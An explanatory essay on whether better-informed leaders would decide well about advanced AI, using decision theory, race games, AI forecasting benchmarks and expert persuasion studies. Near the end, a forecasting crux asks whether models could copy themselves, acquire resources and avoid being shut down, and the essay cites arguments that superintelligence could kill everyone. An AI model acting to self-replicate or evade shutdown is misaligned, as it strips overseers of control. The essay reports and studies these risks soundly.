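# Would better-informed people make good decisions about advanced AI?

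## What is the question, and what would count as a good decision?

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well have two broad strategies. One is for the AI's builders to decide what the right values are, train it to hold them, and rely on it to act well when nobody is watching. The other is to leave the large choices to humans and help them choose better, chiefly by giving them better forecasts, analysis and advice. The second strategy appeals to people who doubt that a company could specify the right values, or that it would. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the hope behind this strategy in *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, which is that the transition is more likely to go well if the people going through it know more, understand their own values and make fewer blunders.

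The question is whether people would make good decisions about advanced AI if they were better informed. Better-informed people know more about what their choices will lead to, but whether they choose well depends on what they want and what they would have to give up to make a good choice.

The four most important decisions are how fast to build more capable systems, when to release one, who controls it, and what to agree with rivals. A small number of people make them, mostly the heads of a few companies and, increasingly in 2026, officials of the US government. The division of authority between these two groups shifted within weeks. In early June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained that an executive order had set up a government review of the most capable models, but that the review was voluntary and gave officials no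 authority to approve or block a launch. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and to clear access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited sources who said that the White House was dictating which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the two companies had until then made themselves. A White House official replied in the same report that the government does not provide approvals for releases. Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September. Anyone who wanted to improve a release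 decision that summer with better evidence would have had difficulty finding out who was making it.

### Four causes of a bad decision

Information here means evidence, forecasts and analysis about what is true or what an action will lead to. Analytical power is the ability to draw correct conclusions from information, whether that ability is one's own or a tool's. People decide badly when they have too little of either, but they can also do so with plenty of both.

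The simplest cause of a bad decision is a false belief. For example, a company might release a model because its testers didn't discover that it can break into hospital networks. The company would have held the model back if they had.

Interests, meaning what a person, company or state stands to gain or lose from a decision, can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Two governments may agree on exactly what a model can do while each wants to be the one that controls it.

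Decisions also depend on incentives, the rewards and penalties attached to each choice, including those that rivals create. For example, a laboratory might release a system now because a competitor will release one next week, even though all its staff would like three more months of testing.

Finally, poor values can lead to bad decisions. Values are what someone cares about for its own sake, including how much weight they give to other people, future people and risk. A leader makes no factual error if they correctly put the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty and go ahead because most of the victims would be strangers or not yet born.

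Many political arguments depend on which of these causes people think is common. In Slate Star Codex's 2018 essay *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasted "mistake theorists", who treat politics as medicine and each other as doctors arguing over a diagnosis, with "conflict theorists", who treat it as war between blocs with different interests. Mistake theorists rely mainly on debate and intelligence, while conflict theorists expect little from debate because they think each side already knows what the other wants, as an employee and a boss do when they discuss a raise. Alexander leaned towards the mistake view, with less confidence than before. In a later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he called simple versions of conflict theory clearly wrong but denied that this makes simple mistake theory right.

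In a comment that Alexander reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), a reader argued that incentive problems belong with conflict, not error, because they are themselves cases of people wanting different things. This objection applies to the list above and has some merit. It still makes sense to keep incentives apart from interests, because incentives can produce a result that everyone involved dislikes and would give something up to escape, whereas in a plain conflict of interests somebody is happy with the outcome.

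Better information directly addresses only one of the four causes, false beliefs. It affects the others indirectly, and can make them better or worse. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) imagines software that analyses public records so well that everyone can see when someone acts out of self-interest, which would give people less incentive to do so. It also calls the proposed tools "double-edged swords", because better forecasts would help schemers too. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts this danger but guesses that people with truly malicious aims are uncommon. That may well be right. But the laboratory that ships three months early isn't acting out of malice, and Qureshi treats failures to coordinate as a separate problem that needs its own tools.

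### A release decision

To see how information affects a decision, suppose a developer has finished a model. There is a 0.8 probability that the model is sound, in which case the developer earns 10 by releasing it. There is a 0.2 probability that it is flawed, in which case the developer loses 5 by releasing it and the rest of society loses 40. The developer has no rival, so it earns 0 if it holds the model back.

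Without a test, the developer expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 from release, so it releases. With a free and perfect test, the developer releases a sound model, shelves a flawed one, and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The test is therefore worth 1 to the developer and 8 to the rest of society, whose expected loss falls from 0.2 × 40 = 8 to zero.

That loss of 40 is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* describes the general problem: shareholders expect a company to maximise profit even when this does serious harm to others. It cites OpenAI's original structure, with a nonprofit board above the business, as an attempt to change that, though probably not a sufficient one. In the example, the externality does damage even without a rival. A test is worth only 1 to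 the developer but 9 to everybody together, so if testing caused a delay that meant a loss of 2 for the developer, it would skip the test.

A decision can be good for the decider, meaning it serves the decider's own ends as well as the evidence allows, or good for everyone affected, and the two can conflict. Releasing the untested model leaves the developer better off by 7, but the others' expected loss is 8, so the overall result is a loss of 1. Adding up gains and losses across people is contentious, and the example leaves out what the public gains from a sound model. Still, those who favour improving human judgement as a strategy hope for decisions that are good for everyone affected.

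Convergence, in which people's beliefs move closer together, also differs from agreement on what to do. The developer and its neighbours may all put the chance of a flaw at 0.2, yet the developer wants to release and the neighbours want it to stop. More evidence about that chance will not settle their disagreement. People can also agree on what to do while holding different beliefs. Releasing benefits this developer whenever the chance of a flaw is below two-thirds, so an executive who believes it is 0.1 and another who believes it is 0.5 will both vote to release.

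### What free information guarantees

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof supporting the intuition that knowing more cannot hurt. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer to bet on a probability that rests on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

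Good compares choosing now with making a free observation and then choosing. Take each act j and each possible result k of the observation, and write f(j, k) for what that act contributes to the expected payoff through that result: the probability of the result, multiplied by what the act is then worth. Someone who chooses now must pick one act and accept its contributions across all the results. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately. And a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums:

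Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

In the release example, releasing contributes 8 through the result "sound" and −1 through the result "flawed", while holding back contributes 0 through both. Choosing now yields 7, the total for releasing, while looking first yields 8, because the decider can release after "sound" and hold back after "flawed". Choosing now and looking first yield the same amount only if one act is best after every result, in which case the evidence doesn't change what the decider does.

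David Blackwell, also a statistician, had by then settled the related question of when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. The worse source must be a garbling of the better one, meaning that it could be produced by adding noise to the better one. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result as three conditions, each of which implies the other two. The first is that one source is a garbling of the other. The second is that every strategy open to a person with the noisy source is open to a person with the clean one. The third is that every Bayesian decider does at least as well with the clean source, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose. (A Bayesian holds probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives.) The result applies to people with good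 or bad aims, and both can expect to get at least as much of what they want with the clean source.

The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions. Getting the information must take no money, time or other resources, so a three-month evaluation doesn't qualify. The decider must maximise expected payoff and update correctly, so the theorem assumes perfect analytical power. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds some technical conditions on the starting probabilities, dynamic consistency (the decider will carry out tomorrow the plan made today) and act-state independence (the decider's action does not change how likely each state of the world is). A rival who watches the decider and responds violates act-state independence. The theorem also covers only a single decider and that decider's own payoffs.

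This restriction to the decider's own payoffs matters even without a rival. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study cases in which one party gathers the evidence and another acts on it, as when a company runs a drug trial and a regulator rules on it. Blackwell's guarantee requires whoever acts to choose, at every belief, the action that is best for the party whose losses are being measured. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that when someone else acts by a different rule, more informative data can leave the party that gathered it worse off.

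Changing the chance of a flaw to 0.7 in the release example shows this. Release is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 to the developer, so it holds the model back and nobody is hurt. Now suppose a well-meaning outsider supplies a weak test that passes most sound models and more than half of the flawed ones. The model passes two times in three, and a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.6. Release is now worth 1 to the developer, so it releases the model, and the rest of society faces an expected loss of 16 where it had faced none. Good's theorem still holds, because the developer gained. A perfect test would not have caused this harm, so the lesson applies to partial information, which is the usual kind.

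### The same decision with a rival

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.2 again, but a rival is now ready to take the market, so the developer loses 8 if it holds back. When the perfect test shows a flaw, the developer still releases the model, because it loses only 5 by doing so. It also releases when the test shows that the model is sound. Since releasing is best for the developer whatever the result, the test is worth nothing to it, and the rest of society's expected loss returns to 8. Nobody lacks information here, since the developer knows when the model is flawed and makes the decision that is best for itself.

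A penalty would change this, and not a large one. Any fine above 3 for releasing a flawed model makes holding back the cheaper course once the test has shown the flaw. The fine needs the test, though. An untested developer would release even if the law made it pay the whole 40, since release would then be worth 8 − 0.2 × 45 = −1, which still beats −8. Information can be quite useless on its own and indispensable once someone has repaired the incentives. (If the rival's model is just as flawed, society suffers whether or not this developer holds back, and a developer in a race will be quick to point that out.)

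Now suppose both developers know their models are flawed, and the numbers stay the same. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, −5 |
| **A releases** | −5, −8 | −5, −5 |

This is a coordination game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the other does and to release if the other releases. A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above three in eight. Here information about the other side can settle the decision, but it may have to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each developer reads its test result in private, A may suspect that B doesn't know A's result and expects A to release, and that suspicion is enough reason for A to release. If they read both results aloud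 in the same room, A has no reason to suspect this. Forethought expects effects of this kind if many people have access to similar analyses.

The game changes if a developer that releases alone also captures the other's customers. They are worth an extra 6, so that developer ends with 1 instead of −5, while the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by releasing, both if B holds back (1 against 0) and if B releases (−5 against −8). The same is true for B, so both release and end at −5, though both would prefer the 0 they would get by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Forecasting B's conduct doesn't help, because A would release even if it were certain that B would hold back. Formal models of AI races are more elaborate, but many of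 their conclusions depend on which of these two games the developers are in.

When there are several players, information can hurt the one who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the case of two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their output at the same moment, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one of them, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing, the leader makes 6 units and the follower's best response is to make 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The follower earns 7 less than before because the leader knows that it will see the leader's output before choosing. It would be better off not seeing that output, provided the leader knew that it couldn't.

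*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) shows that this cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. It also notes that in other games, more information can hurt some or all of the players. *Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, describes a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. In these games, one outcome is best for all the players, so it is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. The coordination game in the table belongs to this class because both developers like mutual restraint best, but the prisoner's dilemma does not, because each developer would most like to release alone. The coordination game also has another equilibrium, in which both developers release and each loses 5, and the theorem does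 not rule it out.

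## Why do some people expect better information to lead to better decisions?

The optimistic case has four premises:

1. The people who make the big decisions about AI understand little of where it is heading.
2. Their ignorance leads them into mistakes that they could have avoided.
3. Tools can reduce this ignorance before the decisions fall due.
4. Once deciders know more, they will act in ways that are good for everyone.

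The last premise is the contested one. Someone can accept all the others, which concern what people know and what software can do, and still think that a well-informed laboratory or government will use its knowledge to gain an advantage.

### What deciders don't know

Forethought thinks the world is moving towards advanced AI with very little idea of the path it is on, where that path could branch, or which options will be open later. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, writes that a leading power can't be sure what the next generation of systems will do, what a rival has built or stolen, or whether to trust its own intelligence agencies on either point. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in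 2023.

Before the current tools existed, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) included "leadership epistemics", roughly the awareness and wisdom of those in charge, among the factors that affect whether an organisation handles dangerous technology safely. It listed incentives and competitive pressure separately, so good judgement at the top was only part of what safety required.

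It is harder to show that ignorance causes the mistakes. Qureshi points to institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades, poor responses to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that every side later regretted. The climate and COVID examples are weak evidence, because scientists had published their findings and the warnings had gone out, but the people in charge failed to act on them. Qureshi grants that people sometimes know about a problem and still do too little, or can't coordinate. The wars are better evidence, since a government that had foreseen the outcome would have had a selfish reason to stay out.

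Ignorance would do more harm if AI sped up change. Qureshi cites an argument by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so that decisions that used to take years would take months. Governments often get a policy wrong, see the results and correct it. At ten times the speed, they would have to get more of it right the first time.

### Three tools

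In February 2026 Forethought sketched three tools that it thinks near-term AI could make possible. One is an automatic forecaster that anyone could use like a search engine. It is meant to be as accurate as superforecasters, people with some of the best records of predicting world events. A user might ask a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The software would turn this into several precise questions that events will settle, look up how often similar things have happened before, search for other relevant evidence, and produce probabilities. It would then explain the answer, including where the precise questions may differ from what the user meant. Developers would have a clear way to improve such a system, because they could score each forecast once the outcome is known.

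Scenario planning would help a user compare courses of action. The user describes a situation and a proposed step. The software picks out the main actors and simulates their decisions, as if they were players in a role-playing game, while a "game master" program judges what happens. After hundreds of runs, it reports how often each outcome came up and where a small change would have led to a different one. This is harder to get right than forecasting, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030 and, as Forethought concedes, a bias in the game master would distort everything that follows from it.

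The remaining sketch automates open-source intelligence, analysis that draws mainly on public material such as financial disclosures, organisational charts and past statements. A reader who clicks on a news story would get a short report on who stands to gain, what the story implies about things nobody has announced, and which explanations fit the evidence. Most of the public can't currently afford this kind of work, though intelligence agencies and large organisations can. The tool would be least effective at uncovering secrets, and Forethought admits that people often most need such analysis when others are hiding the most. Widespread use would also give people more reason to be selective about what they reveal.

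Forethought thinks schemers could gain at least as much from these tools as society at large. If foresight keeps improving with the computing power spent on it, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is still that the tools would do good overall, and it thinks this is most likely if they are widely available.

Good tools might also come too late. Qureshi notes that the technology behind the mRNA vaccines was proven by the mid-2000s, yet the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Companies will build forecasters for financial trading without encouragement, but they have much less commercial reason to build tools for predicting other things or for reasoning about ethics. Qureshi therefore wants a few hundred more people to work on these neglected tools, arguing that having them even a few months sooner could matter if it let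 rivals agree on safety commitments before dangerous systems exist.

### How good the tools are in 2026

Forecasting has come furthest. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers current information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. These questions often concern one-off events and call for judgement. The rest of the benchmark covers data series, such as economic statistics, where machines have an advantage because they can look up a great deal of data.

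Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of human superforecasters, disputes the announcement. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that humans still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on the prediction-platform questions, but that lead had disappeared by July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises an objection that has held up better, which is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI systems that have improved since. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

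A contest on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem, because humans and bots compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, and the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bot also matters a good deal, since a team of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, now thinks they are close. (He has since been working with an AI forecasting company.)

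Even if AI forecasters only matched human ones, that would change a lot, because they are so much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked one AI forecaster for the chance that Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for 8 dollars. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks to answer such a question and cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is why institutions consult them so rarely.

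Nobody will know for years whether any of those answers was good. Most questions in the contests are settled soon, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the same accuracy would carry over to vaguer, longer-range questions, such as when AI will match humans in all areas. Alexander ran into this difficulty when he asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the United States and China would agree a treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies have put much money and effort into getting such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at. He may be right, but he also admitted that he had rejected the forecasters' advice the first time it really challenged his worldview.

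*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement on open-ended questions more directly, using research on AI safety. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. AI models then had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. These pairs had a clear gap in score and came from judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

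The result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research, so the test measures agreement with experts, and a model with better judgement than the experts could score badly. The experts also found the task hard. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they talked to each other, which the models could not do, and the 77% figure comes from pairs that the study selected because people tended to agree on them. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on proposals that answered different research questions.

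Still, the models do much better when a problem comes with a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts chose experiments for fixed research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing power. Anthropic set AI agents to reduce ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly fail to pick better questions.

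AI advice on large decisions has a similar weakness. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes an informal exercise in which the writer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini high-stakes scenarios. The models often started with a detailed analysis when the writer thought they should first have asked whether the person needed more information, more options or more people involved.

So tools can already reduce ignorance about one kind of question, but whether they can do so for another is unproven. The head of a laboratory can get a cheap and probably decent estimate of whether a competitor will release a model before March. The evidence for AI judgement is weakest on questions such as whether the laboratory's safety plan is good enough, or which research would make it so. Most of the important decisions about AI depend on questions of this second kind. The imbalance could even do harm for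 a while, if decision-makers learn a lot about how close their rivals are and little about the risk they are all taking.

### Would people act well on what they learned?

The main argument that better information would lead to better decisions builds on Qureshi's guess that malice is uncommon. On this view, most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand the situation, don't foresee the consequences, or fail to find a solution that would be better for everyone. AI tools could help with all three. For the last, Qureshi has in mind software that searches for deals negotiators would miss and software that monitors whether each side is keeping to the agreement.

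If Qureshi is right about how most harm happens, the optimists have a strong case. But the argument includes little about ordinary self-interest, which can lead people to cause harm without malice or error. Some also doubt that people would listen at all. Alexander observes that many policies continue although no expert supports them, and he sees little reason why adding a machine expert would change that. He hopes that a long run of good forecasts might slowly restore people's trust in expertise.

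Forethought's answer to the problem of self-interest relies on common knowledge. Suppose a company says in public that it wants strict safety rules but lobbies against them in private. A single analyst who works this out can do little. If every legislator, journalist and employee has the same analysis, and knows that the others have it, the company can't count on fooling anyone, and its critics can act together without each having to persuade the rest. The company might then decide the lobbying isn't worth the trouble. This works only on those who would lose something if exposed, such as customers, staff or votes. A government that openly says it wants to lead the world in AI isn't hiding that motive, so better analysis of it would not embarrass the government.

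There are also two arguments that conflicts of interest matter less than they seem because the stakes of advanced AI are so unusual. One is based on what everybody could gain and the other on what everybody could lose.

Drexler bases the argument on what everyone could gain, and calls the approach "Paretotopian" goal alignment. The word combines "utopian" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because a Pareto improvement leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that the near future of AI is too uncertain for any state to be confident of winning a race, and that a state which thought it was losing might do something desperate, even with nuclear weapons. Drexler considers the longer run easier to predict. Advanced AI will greatly expand what people can design and build, and well-informed leaders should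 expect this whoever develops it first. Rivals who understood both points would look for arrangements that benefit all of them without requiring anyone to give up a core interest.

Vast gains alone are not enough for this argument. Suppose two states can either split a total of 10 equally or race, each with an even chance of winning 9 while the loser gets 1. Each expects 5 either way. If AI raises the total to 10,000 and the loser still gets 1, each expects 5,000 either way, so a leader who values every unit of wealth equally has no more reason to share than before. The larger total does favor sharing if extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot. For a leader who counts each doubling as an equal gain, sharing beats racing by about three-quarters of a doubling when the total is 10, and by more than five and a half doublings when it is 10,000.

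The argument therefore works only if leaders have this attitude to wealth and care more about how much they have than about having more than their rivals, since growth can't put more than one state in first place. The states also need some assurance that whoever pulls ahead will keep to the split, so Drexler wants ways for each to check what the others' weapons can do without learning their secrets. He expects the technology for such checks to arrive before the huge increase in productive capacity, which would help.

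The argument from loss starts from the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone, including the people who built it. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says this will happen if developers rush. Some people want to hurry because AI might cure diseases that are killing people now. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built in haste would kill those patients too, and that they would do better to rely on medical research, narrower AI tools and the preservation of their brains until medicine can restore them. If they are right, a purely selfish developer has as much reason to hold back as an altruistic one, and only needs to be convinced of the facts.

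This argument only works if the harm would also fall on the people building the AI. A model that throws millions out of work, or gives one company control over a government, may leave its builders very well off. The builders must also prefer a long wait to a gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves report that some people quietly say they want immortality for themselves and would risk everyone's life for even a small chance of it. They call this villainy, but it isn't a factual mistake. An ageing founder who expects to die in thirty years anyway may understand the odds and still want to take the risk.

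A developer must also consider what its rivals will do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 1 if it alone releases a flawed model and 0 if both it and its rival hold back. Suppose that any release also brings a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that the developer counts its own death as a loss of 100. Releasing alone is now worth 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9, so the developer will hold back if it expects its rival to do so. If it expects the rival to release, and thinks a second release would add no further danger, it faces the same risk of death whatever it does. It will then release too, because losing 5 is still better than losing 8. Fear of a shared catastrophe has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. This is a large improvement, but each developer must now trust that the other also fears the catastrophe.

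A developer must also think catastrophe is likely enough to justify holding back. With these numbers, a developer that puts the chance below one in a hundred will release the model even if its rival holds back. If two developers' estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold, they will not both hold back unless evidence brings their estimates closer together.

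## Do experts who share their evidence about AI risk come to agree?

Two developers who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe could try to reach agreement by sharing their evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that suggests this should work. He showed that if rational people start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if each person has seen evidence that the others have not.

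Suppose Anna and Ben both start 50% confident that a model is safe. Each runs a private test that passes three-quarters of safe models and a quarter of unsafe ones. The model passes Anna's test, so she moves to 75%. It fails Ben's, so he moves to 25%. They tell each other their estimates but not their results. Anna realises that Ben would be at 25% only if the model had failed his test. That result cancels out hers, so she returns to 50%, and Ben does the same.

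Aumann's proof starts with what is common knowledge between Anna and Ben once they have finished talking. Given that knowledge, Anna might still hold any of several bodies of evidence, but all of them must lead her to the same estimate, or Ben couldn't be certain what her estimate is. The probability that the model is safe, given only what is common knowledge, is an average of these identical estimates, so it equals Anna's estimate. Anna and Ben started with the same beliefs, so this probability is the same for both of them. By the same reasoning it equals Ben's estimate, so their estimates must match.

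Real disputes rarely meet these conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any member can take a risky step alone, identifies the assumption of identical starting beliefs as a problem. It adds that whatever makes it hard for people to share data can also make it hard for them to share honest estimates. For example, a company selling a model might distort its estimate, and outsiders may suspect this even when the company has been honest. The theorem also assumes that everyone reasons correctly and knows that the others do, which rules out motivated reasoning, where people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want.

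### How one report can divide two people

To have "the same starting beliefs", two people must agree on how to interpret evidence as well as on how likely the model is to be safe. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 50% again, and both read a reassuring safety report from the company that built the model. Anna thinks companies mostly publish what they find, so she considers the report three times as likely if the model is safe. Ben thinks a company with a dangerous model has the most reason to reassure people, so he considers the report three times as likely if the model is unsafe. Each multiplies their starting odds of 1 to 1 by their own ratio. Anna ends at 3 to 1, or 75%, and Ben ends at 1 to 3, or 25%.

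Neither Anna nor Ben has any private evidence now, so telling each other their estimates won't bring them closer to agreement. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, which requires them to start with the same views about both the model and how companies behave. They agreed at the start only about the model. More reports like the first would move them further apart. If the company publishes a second one, and both treat it as independent of the first, Anna moves to 90% and Ben to 10%.

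Experts may still disagree about AI risk however much evidence they share. Older results showed that people eventually agree if they know how likely each piece of evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false. But the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave people far apart after infinitely many shared observations.

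For example, suppose 70% of a long series of reports on one model are reassuring. Anna and Ben will both learn the 70% figure very precisely, but they won't know whether a safe model or a dangerous one would produce it. To find out, they would need to compare reports on other models with independent evidence of whether those models were safe. Medical researchers can often make this kind of comparison because they can see whether patients recover, but nobody can make it for a catastrophe that would happen only once.

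### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested several times whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade each other. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their most persuasive arguments.

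Experts and superforecasters remained far apart after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group had materially moved the other. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed especially about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, against 2.13% and 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so they disagreed mostly about what would follow.

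Critics questioned whether the tournament was a fair test. One participant complained that discussion within the teams had dwindled. Another had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion while also answering a dozen other questions.

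### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents first show that they can state each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

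The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Both groups read background material, debated on a private forum and wrote out the reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually with a moderator, in which they and someone from the other side summarised each other's views. Most of the sceptics attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

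The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

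Even this small change may not have come from argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them dropped from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, which a discussion could have supplied.

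### The search for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the danger. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions, allowing about ten minutes to forecast each, and allowed about an hour each for four questions.

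One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure how much the answer would narrow the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and took the median pair. The sceptic in this pair put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR announced such a finding, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If 2030 passed without a finding, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts put the chance of a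 finding at 22%, so on average the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%.

This figure is low, but for sceptics it could hardly have been high. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that they would soon put the risk above 1%, their current estimate would already have to be above 0.1%.

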